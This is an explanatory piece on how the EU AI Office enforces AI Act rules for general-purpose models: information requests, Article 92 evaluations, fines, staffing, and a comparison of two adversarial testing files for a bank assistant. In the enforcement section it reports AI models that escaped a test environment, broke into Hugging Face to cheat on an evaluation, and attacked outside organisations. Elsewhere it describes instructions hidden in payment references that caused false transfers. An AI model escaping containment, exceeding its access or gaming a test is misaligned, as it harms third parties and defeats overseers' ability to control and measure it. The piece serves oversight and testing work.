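The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It reviews the records of the bank's supplier, not the bank's own. The bank answers mainly to its financial supervisor and data protection authority. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

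The AI Office usually starts by talking with the company. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases in which dialogue is not sufficient. Engineers can probably speak more freely in such a meeting than in a legal reply, but the public learns little about what the company promised. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a firmer version, a structured dialogue under the Act in which a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission can make them binding.

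The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. A developer that ignores a request, or answers inaccurately, risks a fine for that alone. Companies that have not signed the Code can expect more requests and more detailed ones, according to Christoph.

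If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out how.

The Commission may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. With logging on, the developer could read the evaluators' prompts and train the model to pass their tests. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

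A developer's file is therefore no longer the only evidence. If a developer reports that 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed and the Commission's evaluators find that 10 per cent do, the developer will have to explain the difference, which it can do only with detailed records of its method.

### Orders, deadlines and fines

The Commission can order a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement.

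The maximum fine for a developer is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Three weeks is enough time to organise good records, but a team that never noted which version it attacked could not repeat the test in that time, even if the old model still existed.

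The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. Signatories to the Code are to keep their testing documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, which roughly matches the ten-year limit on fines.

The bank has a small part in this process because it builds its system on another company's model. The AI Office has opened a channel for such companies to report suspected infringements by the model's developer. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before it drops them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure tool for whistleblowers. A tester who knows that a developer removed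 a bad result from its file could use it.

### The first enforcement test

The first serious use of these powers concerns tests that went wrong. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did this to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

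Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

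*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. It adds that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. On a broad reading of the exemption, a developer could run a dangerous test badly and owe the AI Office no explanation. Others argue that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Code somewhat supports that view, because it treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, but the Code cannot extend the Act.

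Incident reporting raises a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Whatever the legal outcome, the incidents are a reason to also record where the test ran, what the system could reach from there, and who was watching. They also cast doubt on the results. If a model steals the answers to a test, that is an important finding about the model, but its score no longer measures the skill being tested. The bank would make a similar mistake if it tested the transfer tool on a copy left connected to real accounts.

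### Who reads the files

A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. The AI safety team, which evaluates models, had 38 of them, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Other counts of the safety team range from 36 to "over 40". Stan's article gives the lower figure, and *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the higher one to the European Parliament. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two teams in 2027, if the budget allows.

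If 38 people did nothing but reviews, at the pace of METR's autumn review of Anthropic, they could complete about 15 in eleven weeks, each on a single question. That would cover one question at each of the 5 to 15 companies the Code's drafters had in mind. But the Code names four risks, and the leading companies release new models every few weeks.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, another campaign group, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts also helps the AI Office, and held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

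A small staff has to rely on what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Until the EU has that capacity, a polished file has a fair chance of going unchallenged. An honest developer can make checking easier by opening its file with a two-page list of its worst findings and where to find the evidence for each.

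### When and why the testing stopped

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that better access will not solve the whole problem. Developers make many judgements that look technical but depend partly on values, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The rules do not compel developers to disclose these judgements as decisions.

Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 requests correctly, refuses 40 and fails 30. Its score is 70 per cent if refusals count as successes and 30 per cent if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it to some extent, but did not identify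 it in the report as a choice.

The reason a developer stopped testing is harder to see in its file. A developer that stopped because it had completed its plan could leave the same file as one that stopped because the launch date had arrived or because the last three days had produced alarming results.

The criticism is slightly too strong when applied to the Code, which tells signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and provide them on request. But the developer judges which decisions are key, and the AI Office has to know what to ask for. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Developers would have to explain each judgement but could decide as they liked. Some would no doubt answer with stock phrases. The AI Office could at least compare the answers, and it would have reason to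 ask more if developers reported for five models in a row that they had stopped testing "after sufficient coverage".

The bank can deal with this in one paragraph of its own record. It should give the planned and actual end dates, the stopping rule, the name of the person who ended the testing, and what the testers were trying on the last day. It should also say whether they had just found a promising new attack.

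### Two files for the same assistant

Suppose a reviewer receives two files about the bank's assistant, both titled "adversarial testing report". For File A, a developer at the bank ran 5,000 stock prompts through a harness one night. The pass rate was 99.6 per cent, and nobody followed up. For File B, two outside experts spent 15 days each attacking the assistant, supported by 600 automated attempts. They caused two false transfers with instructions hidden in payment references. The bank changed the transfer tool so that customers must confirm each new recipient on a separate screen. A third expert then attacked the new version for five days, with 600 new automated attempts, and no money moved.

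| | File A | File B | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Supplier's model only | Model, instructions, transfer tool and login; call centre excluded, with a reason | B covers the parts that move money |
| Method | Fixed prompts, one try each | Adaptive attacks in the role of a stated fraud ring | B is closer to a real attack |
| Effort | 5,000 attempts | 1,200 attempts and 35 expert days | A has more attempts, B far more work |
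| Tester | Developer of the assistant | Three outside experts | B, though the bank paid them |
| Findings | 20 failures, which nobody examined | Two false transfers, fixed and retested | B led to a safer assistant |
| Pass mark | None; 99.6 per cent is only a result | One false transfer stops the launch, agreed beforehand | B committed the bank in advance |

The scope alone makes File A almost useless for the launch decision. The harness was never connected to the transfer tool, so no prompt could have moved money, however weak the assistant was. The stock prompts are also public, so the supplier may have trained its model to refuse them.

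The 20 failures are the most valuable part of File A, and nobody read them. They might be 20 mild insults, or 20 ways to make the model act as if a customer has logged in. If attacks generally succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time, a ring with 100 tries would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. Failing to follow up on them is also one of the clearest signs of checkbox compliance.

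File A is at least easy to repeat, so the bank should keep the 5,000 prompts as a monthly check on the whole assistant.

File B cost much more than File A. At 1,500 euros a day, the experts' time alone comes to 52,500 euros, while the prompts for File A might have cost 100 euros.

File B still has serious weaknesses. Its 600 clean retests are too few for the bank's own target. Even if they were independent, they would not rule out a success rate of 0.5 per cent per try, which would give the ring a 39 per cent chance of success. The bank can justify the launch only by showing that the new confirmation screen works even when an attacker controls the model, and a reviewer should look for that argument in the safety case.

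The automated attempts also missed both flaws the experts found. A clean automated retest with the same kind of attack is therefore weak evidence, and most of the assurance comes from one person's five days of work. Nobody planted flaws to measure how much that person would normally find.

A reviewer should ask who chose the experts, whether they hope for more work from the bank, and whether the separate test of the call centre took place. The server logs should show the attacks on the dates in the file. The reviewer should also compare the model version in the file with the one customers are using. If the supplier replaced the model a week after the retest, the bank needs new tests before it can rely on File B.
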